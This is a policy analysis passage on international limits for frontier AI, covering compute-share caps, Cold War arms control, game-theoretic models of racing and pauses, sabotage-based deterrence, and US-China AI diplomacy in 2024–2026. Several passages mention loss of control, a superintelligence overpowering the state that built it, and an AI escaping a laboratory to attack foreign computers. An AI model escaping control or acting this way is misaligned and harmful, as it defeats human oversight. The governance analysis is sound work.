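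Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what slowing the frontier would mean in practice. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a specific method that bans no line of research. Each company would report how it divides its computing among customers, safety work and research to make models more capable, and an independent auditor would check the report. A cap would then limit the share used for research to make models more capable. In their example, a company devotes 64 percent of its computing to such research. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and they would use that time to prepare a stronger agreement.

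Tadepalli's formula for software progress, in which research computing has an exponent of 0.45, gives a sense of the effect. With the same research labour, cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent would slow progress to

(15 ÷ 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52

or about half its previous pace. If the cap also left fewer chips for AI systems that do research, the slowdown would be greater. At half the pace, a sixfold yearly improvement would become about 2.4-fold, and a fixed limit on training would take nearly twice as long to loosen by the same amount.

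The cap avoids the hardest question in MIRI's draft, what counts as a dangerous idea, but auditors would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. A company could describe an experiment as safety work, and sometimes it would be right, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better usually makes it more useful too. To check each other's figures, rival governments would also need the detailed computing records that Daley warns could expose their secrets.

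## Would either side gain from accepting limits?

Even if inspectors could verify a limit, both governments would have to prefer it to racing. In Hal Brands's account, Washington and Moscow reached that point in the 1970s, when they were in a rough stalemate and one more missile no longer mattered much. If he is right, the United States and China may have to race to a similar stalemate before either wants to stop.

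### Parity and the missile freeze

The dates fit this account fairly well. In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union then built long-range missiles quickly, and it turned down President Lyndon Johnson's requests for serious talks until late in his term, when it had nearly caught up. SALT I froze both sides at rough parity in missile launchers. Schelling approved, because neither side could destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack, and the ABM Treaty stopped either from building defenses that could block retaliation. Under those conditions, more missiles would have given either side very little advantage.

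Cameron, whose essay describes these events, also gives evidence that doesn't fit this explanation. President John F. Kennedy had realized by 1963 that striking first would not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. If extra missiles lose their value at that point, the superpowers should have wanted to stop adding them nearly a decade before they did.

President Nixon also saw a use for more weapons, and wanted as many programmes under way as possible so that he would have something to bargain with. But the Vietnam War had turned much of the public against military spending, and in August 1969 his missile defence system got through the Senate by one vote. By late 1970 he needed a diplomatic success, though he privately shared many of the doubts of critics who thought SALT I gave too much away. He gave up missiles that Congress probably wouldn't have funded, and in return the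 Soviet build-up stopped. The United States gained from this limit, but the gain came as much from American political weakness as from parity.

### Cameron's account of superpower motives

Cameron argues that the treaties of 1963 to 1972 were largely meant to protect the two superpowers' joint dominance, because both feared that challenges to it could start a war. The most dangerous challenge was a possible West German bomb. The partial test ban made it much harder for countries without nuclear weapons to develop them, and it came with an unwritten bargain that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone.

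Both governments also worried about poorer countries. China tested a bomb in 1964, when the CIA thought the country was close to bare subsistence, and US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had estimated that India, Israel, Sweden and several others might follow. A regional power with nuclear weapons could defy both superpowers or drag them into its wars. The two governments responded with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, wrote in 1976 that these agreements served a joint interest in keeping "the existing distribution of power".

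Unlike the parity account, this explains why the race in technology went on. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons, and the promise became less believable as Soviet forces grew. American officials thought better weapons would reassure allies who might otherwise build their own. "To our allies and the public, appearances matter," Nixon told his National Security Council. His administration therefore signed SALT I while developing a new land-based missile, submarine missile and bomber. The historian John Maurer adds that the freeze moved the competition from numbers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, to technology, where the United States was strong.

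Parity probably helps explain why the two sides froze launchers in 1972 and not earlier. But Cameron's account covers more of the treaties and suggests that unequal powers can agree if they fear the same outsiders. Washington and Beijing might gain in this way from keeping the most dangerous AI away from others, as Kissinger and Allison proposed. Such a deal would restrain other countries more than the United States and China, and those countries would resent it, as many governments resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to sign that treaty, and France and China stayed out for decades. The deal would also do nothing to limit algorithms. A government that leads in AI methods has the same reason to leave them out of a treaty as Nixon had to leave out new missile technology.

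### A game between two states

A simple game shows how a government's choice depends on what it expects of its rival. Two states each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or race. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for the state that is choosing.

| Choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

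If *q* is the probability that the other state holds back, then

value of holding back = 4*q*

value of racing = 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

A state does better by holding back if the chance that the other will do the same is more than two-thirds. Both states like joint restraint best, but they will still race if each thinks the other is only 60 percent likely to hold back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

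Now suppose racing alone is worth 5. The value of racing rises to 2 + 3*q*, which is more than 4*q* whatever the other state does. Both states race and each get 2, although they could each have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises can't solve it, because each state would break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

Detection can solve it. Suppose there is a probability *d* that the honest state discovers the cheating in time to start racing too, so that both get 2. Cheating on an honest partner is then worth 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than 4 once *d* is above one-third. Inspectors don't have to catch most cheats. But if they catch barely a third, each state must also be almost certain that the other intends to comply. Taking account of both probabilities, holding back pays if

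*q* > 2(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 + *d*)

| Chance of timely detection | Confidence needed that the other will comply |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100 percent |
| 1/2 | 67 percent |
| 2/3 | 40 percent |
| 9/10 | 11 percent |

Good inspections therefore make up for a lack of trust, as supporters of arms control have long argued. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether the payoff from racing alone is 3 or 5.

### The prize and the shared danger

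In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence is worth less than joint restraint. They start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race, who think that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman say that if these beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the winner.

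One danger for the leading country is that a rival expecting to end up at its mercy would try to steal the technology or stop the project by force. Theft would end the country's lead, and the rival would have more reason to attack if its spies failed.

Losing control of the system is another danger. An advantage can only be decisive if AI improves too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it. A system able to defeat every other army could also defeat the state that built it. Even if the state keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the courts, the legislature and everyone else in their own country, so democracy in the United States might not survive an American victory.

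Katzke and Futerman's example shows why these dangers might not be enough to prevent a race. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building one below 10 percent. Fear of the technology leads to restraint only when each government is fairly confident that the other won't build it.

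They reply that it doesn't need to be very confident, because so much is at stake. In the game above, if joint restraint is worth 10 instead of 4 and racing alone is worth 3, the confidence needed falls from 67 percent to 22 percent. They also think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than AI in general. It would need the largest data centres, and no economy would depend on superintelligence before anyone had built it. They concede that better algorithms could shrink these projects and make them harder to control.

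People who expect a decisive advantage value the prize much more highly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, wrote in 2024 that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. A government that believes this, and that it can control what it builds, will value racing alone at 5.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, put both views into one model. Each country either develops AGI at a careful pace or speeds up by spending less on safety. One of them gets AGI in any case. The first to get it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country speeds up, both bear a cost *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. A careful country facing a hasty one still has a chance *x* of finishing first, but it is less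 than half. Speeding up while the other stays careful pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, so the left side is 24. If the shared cost is 10, each country speeds up whatever the other does, and each ends up with 50 when it could have had 60. If the shared cost is 30, neither wants to be the first to speed up. So despite the study's title, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the prize is large compared with the danger.

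The same payoffs show how much confidence restraint requires:

confidence needed = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) ÷ *c*

If the shared harm is 30, staying careful makes sense for each country only if it thinks the other is at least 80 percent likely to do the same. The threshold falls to 24 percent if the harm is 100. In Tan's winner-takes-all model, the danger did not affect the comparison because someone was bound to deploy AGI and cause it. It matters here because the two countries can avoid the extra danger together.

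Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. A country that cheats can then expect its rival to speed up for good. If AGI still seems far away, this threat can keep both countries careful, as long as they do better in the meantime when both are careful than when both hurry. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because less time is left to punish a cheat. Governments that want an agreement therefore have a reason to make one early.

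The model assumes that both countries see the same prize and the same danger. If one government thinks the danger is small, it will speed up, and the other will follow once it realizes this. This is why Kokotajlo's doubt that Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously matters, as does confidence within American laboratories that they can manage the risk.

### An agreement that gets harder to keep

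Even if both governments want a pause, it may not last. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to show how a pause could break down without either side cheating or changing its mind. Gan also uses the model to test agreements such as Plan A.

In the example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If only the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because at first it gets 81 percent of its progress from methods that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year and stay ahead. For a longer pause, both have to stop.

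During a joint pause the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after two years each has 16 times as much. A follower that secretly restarted its research at that point would catch up in 5.7 months. The leader would have only that long to detect the restart and respond, compared with 12 months at the start of the pause.

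The payoffs resemble those in the game above. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1. To deter a breakout, the chance of catching it in time must be at least

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1) ≈ 32 percent

That is close to the one-third in the earlier game. But when the time to respond is half as long, inspectors have to work twice as fast to have the same chance, which costs twice as much in Gan's model. Before monitoring costs, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing. The table shows how the cost of monitoring uses up that gain.

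| Months into the pause | Months to respond to a breakout | Cost of monitoring | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain from accepting limits ends at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than bear the burden of inspections. Gan then changes one condition at a time.

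| Change to the example | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, with checks | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| The leader needs a month to restart after detecting a breakout | Month 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |

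Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries are willing to give up more to keep it. The 31.8-month figure is a limit of the model. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 too little time remains for a cheating country to catch up before the pause ends.

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The speed of AI progress and the follower's lag come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the risk that inspectors would learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle. And with the least monitoring that would deter a rational government from attempting a breakout, a country that tried anyway would succeed 68 percent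 of the time.

The direction of the result is more convincing than the dates. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, cheating takes less and less time. Better methods would presumably have the same effect, so a pause in training would last longer if it also limited new chips and research. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, much longer than any of the periods in the table.

Gan also finds a problem with relying on fear to hold an agreement together. In the main example, a race is dangerous but bearable. When Gan instead uses the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause brings an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Early in the pause, the leader would rather let a cheating follower go ahead than make things worse by racing, and the follower can foresee this, so it has no reason to fear being caught.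 Safety research during the pause later makes a race survivable enough for the leader's threat to race to be believable. If the danger is as great as some people fear, a state might not always answer racing with racing, though Katzke and Futerman assume it will.

### Why equals may find it harder

In Gan's model, a deal on AI gets harder as China catches up, the opposite of what we would expect if parity made the Cold War agreements possible. A follower that matched the leader's computing power but was still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original cost no agreement would hold even at the start.

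If the two countries were also equal in capability, any secret advance would immediately put the cheating country ahead. Whether the agreement holds would then depend on how long a lead must be to decide the contest. If a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, the agreement holds until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, it never holds.

The Cold War result was different because a small lead in missiles was useless. Each superpower could still strike back after an attack, so a country that cheated by hiding a few hundred missiles would still have faced retaliation. The certainty of retaliation mattered more than equal numbers. In Gan's model, a lead in AI is valuable as soon as a country has it. The parity lesson applies to AI only if something similar makes a small lead useless.

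Nuclear weapons might still do that. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, advanced AI could help find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, but it is also likely to help conceal them with better decoys and false signals. Any decisive lead might therefore be short and hard to recognize. The essay also notes that earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread. If AI spreads as slowly, arriving first will be worth less than Aschenbrenner and Tan expect.

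For now, the United States and China look more like Gan's leader and follower than like equals. Chinese models have trailed by about half a year, and China is much further behind in chips. If Gan's model is roughly right, the best time for an agreement is before China catches up. But the follower also has to gain enough from the deal. If the leader could expect 55 percent of the control over AI instead of half, the agreement would hold only until month 10.8, because the follower would gain less by cooperating and be more tempted to break out. If the follower could expect 55 percent, the agreement would hold until month 25.7. A deal would therefore be easier if China, though behind in technology, could count on at least an equal share of control, and easier still with slightly more.

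### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would model AI policy on the Cold War's nuclear deterrence rather than its arms control. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed an AI version, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this arrangement, no state would try to gain dominance through AI, because each would know that its rivals would disrupt the project before it succeeded.

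In the two-state game, such a threat lowers the value of racing alone, and it works even if the rival signs no agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that it differs from nuclear deterrence because the attack comes before the harm, not in revenge for it. They want governments to discuss which projects would provoke a response, especially those in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. They also advise against protecting projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a drastic escalation. The ABM Treaty followed a similar logic by leaving both countries open to retaliation.

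The most serious objection is that governments may not know when to act. In 1949 American and British aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, but a breakthrough in AI would leave no such trace. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that rivals will watch chips and data centres and miss new algorithms. The success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. A government that misread the evidence might attack a site that served ordinary customers, or do nothing while its rival pulled ahead. If each side feared an imminent attack, each would have a reason to strike first.

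Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create these risks, whether or not governments adopted their proposal. They have a point, since Katzke and Futerman also expect such a race to provoke attacks. But a threat that depends on good information becomes less reliable when the information is poor. Hendrycks and Khoja would improve the information with inspections and transparency, which require much of the same cooperation as an arms control agreement.

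Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might carry on, but say it would have to spend heavily on protection and would progress more slowly. That would be useful, but it is closer to delay than to deterrence. Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could get far enough ahead to justify an attack, since the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a few months could become a huge lead once AI does its own research. David Abecassis expects that stage to last days or weeks, too short for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it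 at months or years.

Sabotage could also become routine in the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a single round between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. The outlook worsens when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first. It improves only when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

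Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors a combination of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Resilience could help even without an agreement. A country whose nuclear forces and computer networks could withstand a rival's best AI would have less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to race.

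## Do present relations between the great powers allow an agreement?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed some of their Cold War agreements during or just after their worst quarrels, although Brands counts an easing of tension among the conditions that made such agreements possible. People who expect no deal on AI often point to the hostility among the United States, China and Russia.

### Cold War agreements in good years and bad

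| Years | Relations | Arms control |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–63 | The Cuban Missile Crisis | Hotline and partial test ban within a year |
| 1968–69 | Soviet-led troops invade Czechoslovakia | President Johnson calls off the opening of talks on strategic arms, which start 15 months later |
| 1972 | The United States bombs North Vietnam and mines its harbours | SALT I and the ABM Treaty |
| 1979–80 | Soviet troops invade Afghanistan | President Jimmy Carter asks the Senate to put SALT II aside |
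| 1983 | American missiles arrive in Western Europe, amid a war scare | Soviet negotiators walk out |
| 1985–91 | Mikhail Gorbachev comes to power and relations improve | Talks resume and lead to the INF Treaty and START I |

The United States and the Soviet Union were on very bad terms over Vietnam in spring 1972. On May 8 President Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong, a port that Soviet supply ships used, although he was due in Moscow two weeks later. Some of his advisers expected the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to cancel the summit. Brezhnev went ahead, and the two men signed SALT I on May 26. Sokov, who took part in the START talks as a Soviet diplomat, argues that the Soviet Union was more deeply involved on North Vietnam's side than the United States and NATO are on Ukraine's today.

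Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan six months after SALT II was signed, and Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate in protest. Both governments still kept to most of its limits for several years.

In each case a superpower was fighting in a third country, so the fighting alone can't explain why one agreement survived and the other didn't. Sokov argues that leaders choose how much a quarrel will affect arms control. Nixon wanted détente and kept Vietnam from spoiling it, whereas Carter used the treaty to show how seriously he took the invasion. Sokov therefore rejects the common view that governments can keep arms control separate from the rest of their relationship. In his account, arms control rose and fell with American-Soviet relations and couldn't repair them. Talks on intermediate-range and strategic missiles began in 1981 and 1982, but in autumn 1983 Moscow apparently mistook a NATO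 exercise, Able Archer, for preparations to attack.

Sokov links the Soviet walkout of 1983 to that crisis, but the immediate cause was that the United States had begun to deploy the missiles under negotiation. A dispute over the subject of the talks may do them more damage than a distant war. If so, American chip controls threaten an AI agreement more directly than the war in Ukraine does.

Sokov thinks the months after a serious crisis may also be particularly favourable for an agreement, because both sides want to steady the relationship by doing something constructive together. But the test ban came quickly after the Cuban missile crisis partly because delegations had been meeting since the late 1950s and knew the subject well. If an AI disaster frightened the American and Chinese governments next year, their negotiators would have no such preparation.

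### What the negotiators had that is missing now

Sokov's most basic lesson is that governments have to negotiate. The two superpowers negotiated for all but about five years between 1969 and 1991, while Washington and Moscow did so for only about five years between 1992 and 2025.

He thinks serious negotiation requires long and frequent meetings. After New START, American and Russian officials held a "Strategic Stability Dialogue", usually for a day or two twice a year, which left time for little more than reading out formal statements. Cold War delegations met daily for weeks or months. More than once during the START I talks, one side rejected a proposal because the other hadn't understood its concerns, and long discussion produced a version that both could accept.

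Washington and Moscow have tried this kind of work twice in recent years. Working groups came close to success in 2020, and others made a promising start in December 2021 and January 2022. After Russia attacked Ukraine, the United States decided not to resume the talks, although Russia said it was ready to continue. In 2023 the United States was willing to resume them, but by then Russia refused.

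Sokov also says deadlocked negotiators may need a new mandate. Talks on conventional forces in Europe were stuck from the 1970s until the mid-1980s, when the governments negotiated a new mandate. The new talks produced a treaty in 1990. Talks on limiting algorithms could stall too, and the governments might then do better to start new talks on limiting chips.

Sokov is gloomier about two other conditions. After 1962 both alliances avoided even small direct clashes, because they feared that any clash could end in nuclear war. He thinks this fear is now much weaker. Cold War governments also expected their conflict to last for decades and wanted to make it safer, whereas Russia and the West now each think the conflict can be won soon, or suspect the other of trying to win it soon. He wasn't writing about AI, but a government that expects to win an AI race within a few years similarly has little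 reason to bargain over rules for a long rivalry.

### Nuclear arms control after New START

The United States and Russia have already failed to preserve their last limits on strategic weapons. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to respect New START's main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that President Trump turned the offer down and let the treaty lapse in February without trying to negotiate a successor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. By December neither Russia nor China was negotiating with the United States.

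China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each keep roughly 4,000 in their military stockpiles. A fair formula is hard to find because a freeze would lock China into third place, while an equal limit at New START's 1,550 deployed warheads would let it more than double its arsenal. Limits on chips raise the same problem. A freeze on computing power would preserve the American lead, and an equal cap would stop American growth while China continued to build.

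The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific governments, and issued a joint "Declaration toward Peace". Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) lists four short points. The leaders want to reform the United Nations, increase the supply of refined fuel, and stop international courts from abusing their jurisdiction. On nuclear weapons, they repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation.

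The declaration doesn't limit any weapons or mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the leaders announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials would stay in touch at working level.

Most of the nuclear point is old. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. The five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. The promised dialogue has no date, place or agenda. According to *Arms Control Today*, the five permanent members have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible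 results on arms control.

A vague statement can lead to a real agreement within a few years, and the INF Treaty came only two years after Reagan and Gorbachev's statement of 1985. But American and Soviet delegations had resumed formal negotiations eight months before that statement, whereas the leaders in 2026 had only a vague sentence and a promise to talk. In 1987 the American and Soviet governments also agreed to open centres in both capitals to exchange information about nuclear risks.

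### US-China diplomacy on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have talked about AI more often than about nuclear weapons. Their first intergovernmental meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, lasted a day. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two governments held no second round while President Biden was in office, but in November 2024 he and Xi made their statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Both governments published it in nearly the same words.

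Trump and Xi have met unusually often, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling their meetings "historic in their frequency". Trump went to Beijing in May, Xi came to Washington in September, they met again in Shenzhen, and they are due to meet in Miami in December. The Beijing summit gave the relationship a slogan, "constructive strategic stability", which CGTN's article of that name explains as a promise of continuing stability in which the two sides manage their differences. But Xi also received Putin in Beijing in May. According to Gulf Today (2026), the two condemned American nuclear policy as irresponsible and planned to cooperate on many subjects, including AI.

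AI returned to the agenda in September through the trade talks. The day after Xi arrived in Washington, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a statement by China's commerce ministry that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement. At the end of his visit, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

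The American and Chinese accounts differ in ways that matter more each time. For September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the White House's wording, and *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese version. For Shenzhen, the American account is Bessent's, from a television interview reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese account.

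| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The talks (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Next round | By November | "to be held in November" |
| Warnings (September) | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |

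The September accounts agree on substance, and neither government promised to limit anything. The White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, but Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence". In a November 10 speech quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange their best ways of testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports the same speech and adds that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development.

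The incident channel is useful only if each side knows when to use it. Berkowitz notes that neither government has said what kind of incident would call for a warning. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements also don't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Even in a seemingly obvious case, such as an AI that escaped from a laboratory and attacked computers abroad, a government that reported the incident would be admitting that its companies had lost control of a system, and might reveal what that system could do.

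It is unclear whether the November round took place. It was still due on November 17, and neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention it. The presidents discussed AI two days later, so officials may have counted that as progress in the dialogue. By Sokov's standard, one session in September and possibly another in November hardly amount to negotiations.

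### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. It appears to cover far more than the 2024 statement, because most military decisions have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But he described its scope in two ways in the same interview, saying that humans would be involved in "any" military decision that an AI makes and also that the rule covers "major" military operations. A drone that chose on its own to attack a single vehicle would break the first version but might be allowed under the second.

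Xinhua's account doesn't mention military decisions. It reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, which could refer to civilian as well as military systems. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's version says Trump also called for cooperation but describes no mechanism. Trump told reporters only that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

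The 2024 statement is therefore narrower but firmer, because anyone can quote the same sentence to either government. An American official who accused China of breaking the Shenzhen promise would be citing one that China has never published. The Shenzhen wording is also weaker, since a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

The understanding still has some value. It requires little change from the armed forces, since a Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and states tend to keep promises that demand little of them. If officials agreed on a common text in Miami, they would have a second pledge on use, in addition to the one on nuclear weapons.

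Russia is not party to either pledge. When the three leaders met in Shenzhen, they repeated a sentence about nuclear war but didn't add that humans should decide on nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France had each made that promise by 2022, and China made it jointly with the United States in 2024. Putin would have given up little by agreeing in public, and a promise from the country with the largest arsenal would have been worth having. The omission suggests that little work had gone into the text.

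### Chips, Taiwan and American politics

Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The rule took effect on November 19, the day of the summit. Bessent, who speaks for the United States on the AI dialogue, also defended the restrictions in an interview. He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

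Export controls don't rule out arms control. The United States and its allies coordinated a ban on selling advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after the Cold War, and during that time the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, the INF Treaty and START I. But those treaties dealt with missiles that the Soviet Union could build for itself. An AI agreement would probably have to cover the same chips that the United States is denying to China, so China could see a joint limit as a way to make the denial permanent.

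Washington could also offer to relax its chip controls if Beijing accepted inspections, much as Nixon wanted weapons programmes partly so that he could give them up in a bargain. It hasn't done so, and China's interest may be limited, since Bessent says Chinese companies have still ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy. Access to rented computing would probably be a more valuable concession.

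Disputes over Taiwan have interrupted talks before. China suspended military contacts with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island, and they resumed only after Xi met Biden in November 2023. In July 2024 Beijing broke off nuclear arms control talks that had barely started, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen Xi again told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions, and according to Xinhua, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Beijing could easily suspend an AI dialogue too if it depends on goodwill.

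The incident channel is most exposed to this danger, since both sides will need it most when relations are worst. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and Beijing declined. A Soviet leader might have answered, but Chinese officials have tended to treat such calls as a favour that depends on American behaviour. They also argue that a crisis line encourages confrontation by making it feel safer.

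In American politics, the president is the main obstacle at present. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that its bad elements needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he then said the United States would oppose "anything to control and stifle SI". In September he had also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He could consistently approve of the channel and the military pledge, because neither slows an American company, but he would have to change his mind to accept a limit on algorithms.

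A later president who wanted a limit would need the support of Congress. A treaty requires the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Nixon avoided this requirement for the SALT I missile freeze by submitting it as an interim agreement, which a simple majority in each house could approve. Congress approved it but added a demand, drafted by Senator Henry Jackson, that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Senators might make a similar demand about chips, which China would find hard to accept.

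Republicans lost control of Congress in November, but the new Democratic majority may not welcome a deal. Charles Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called the three-way summit a "historic embarrassment" and a betrayal. Some members of Congress want stricter controls on chips for China, while several bills would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The bills address only American companies, but they could matter for diplomacy because Washington can hardly promise to restrain its laboratories without legal power over them. None had become law by early December.

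### Votes and signatures

Outside their own meetings, the three governments have mostly avoided commitments on military AI, and they have become less willing to make them.

| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, military-AI summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint, military-AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
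| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | For | For | Against |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Declaration, military-AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

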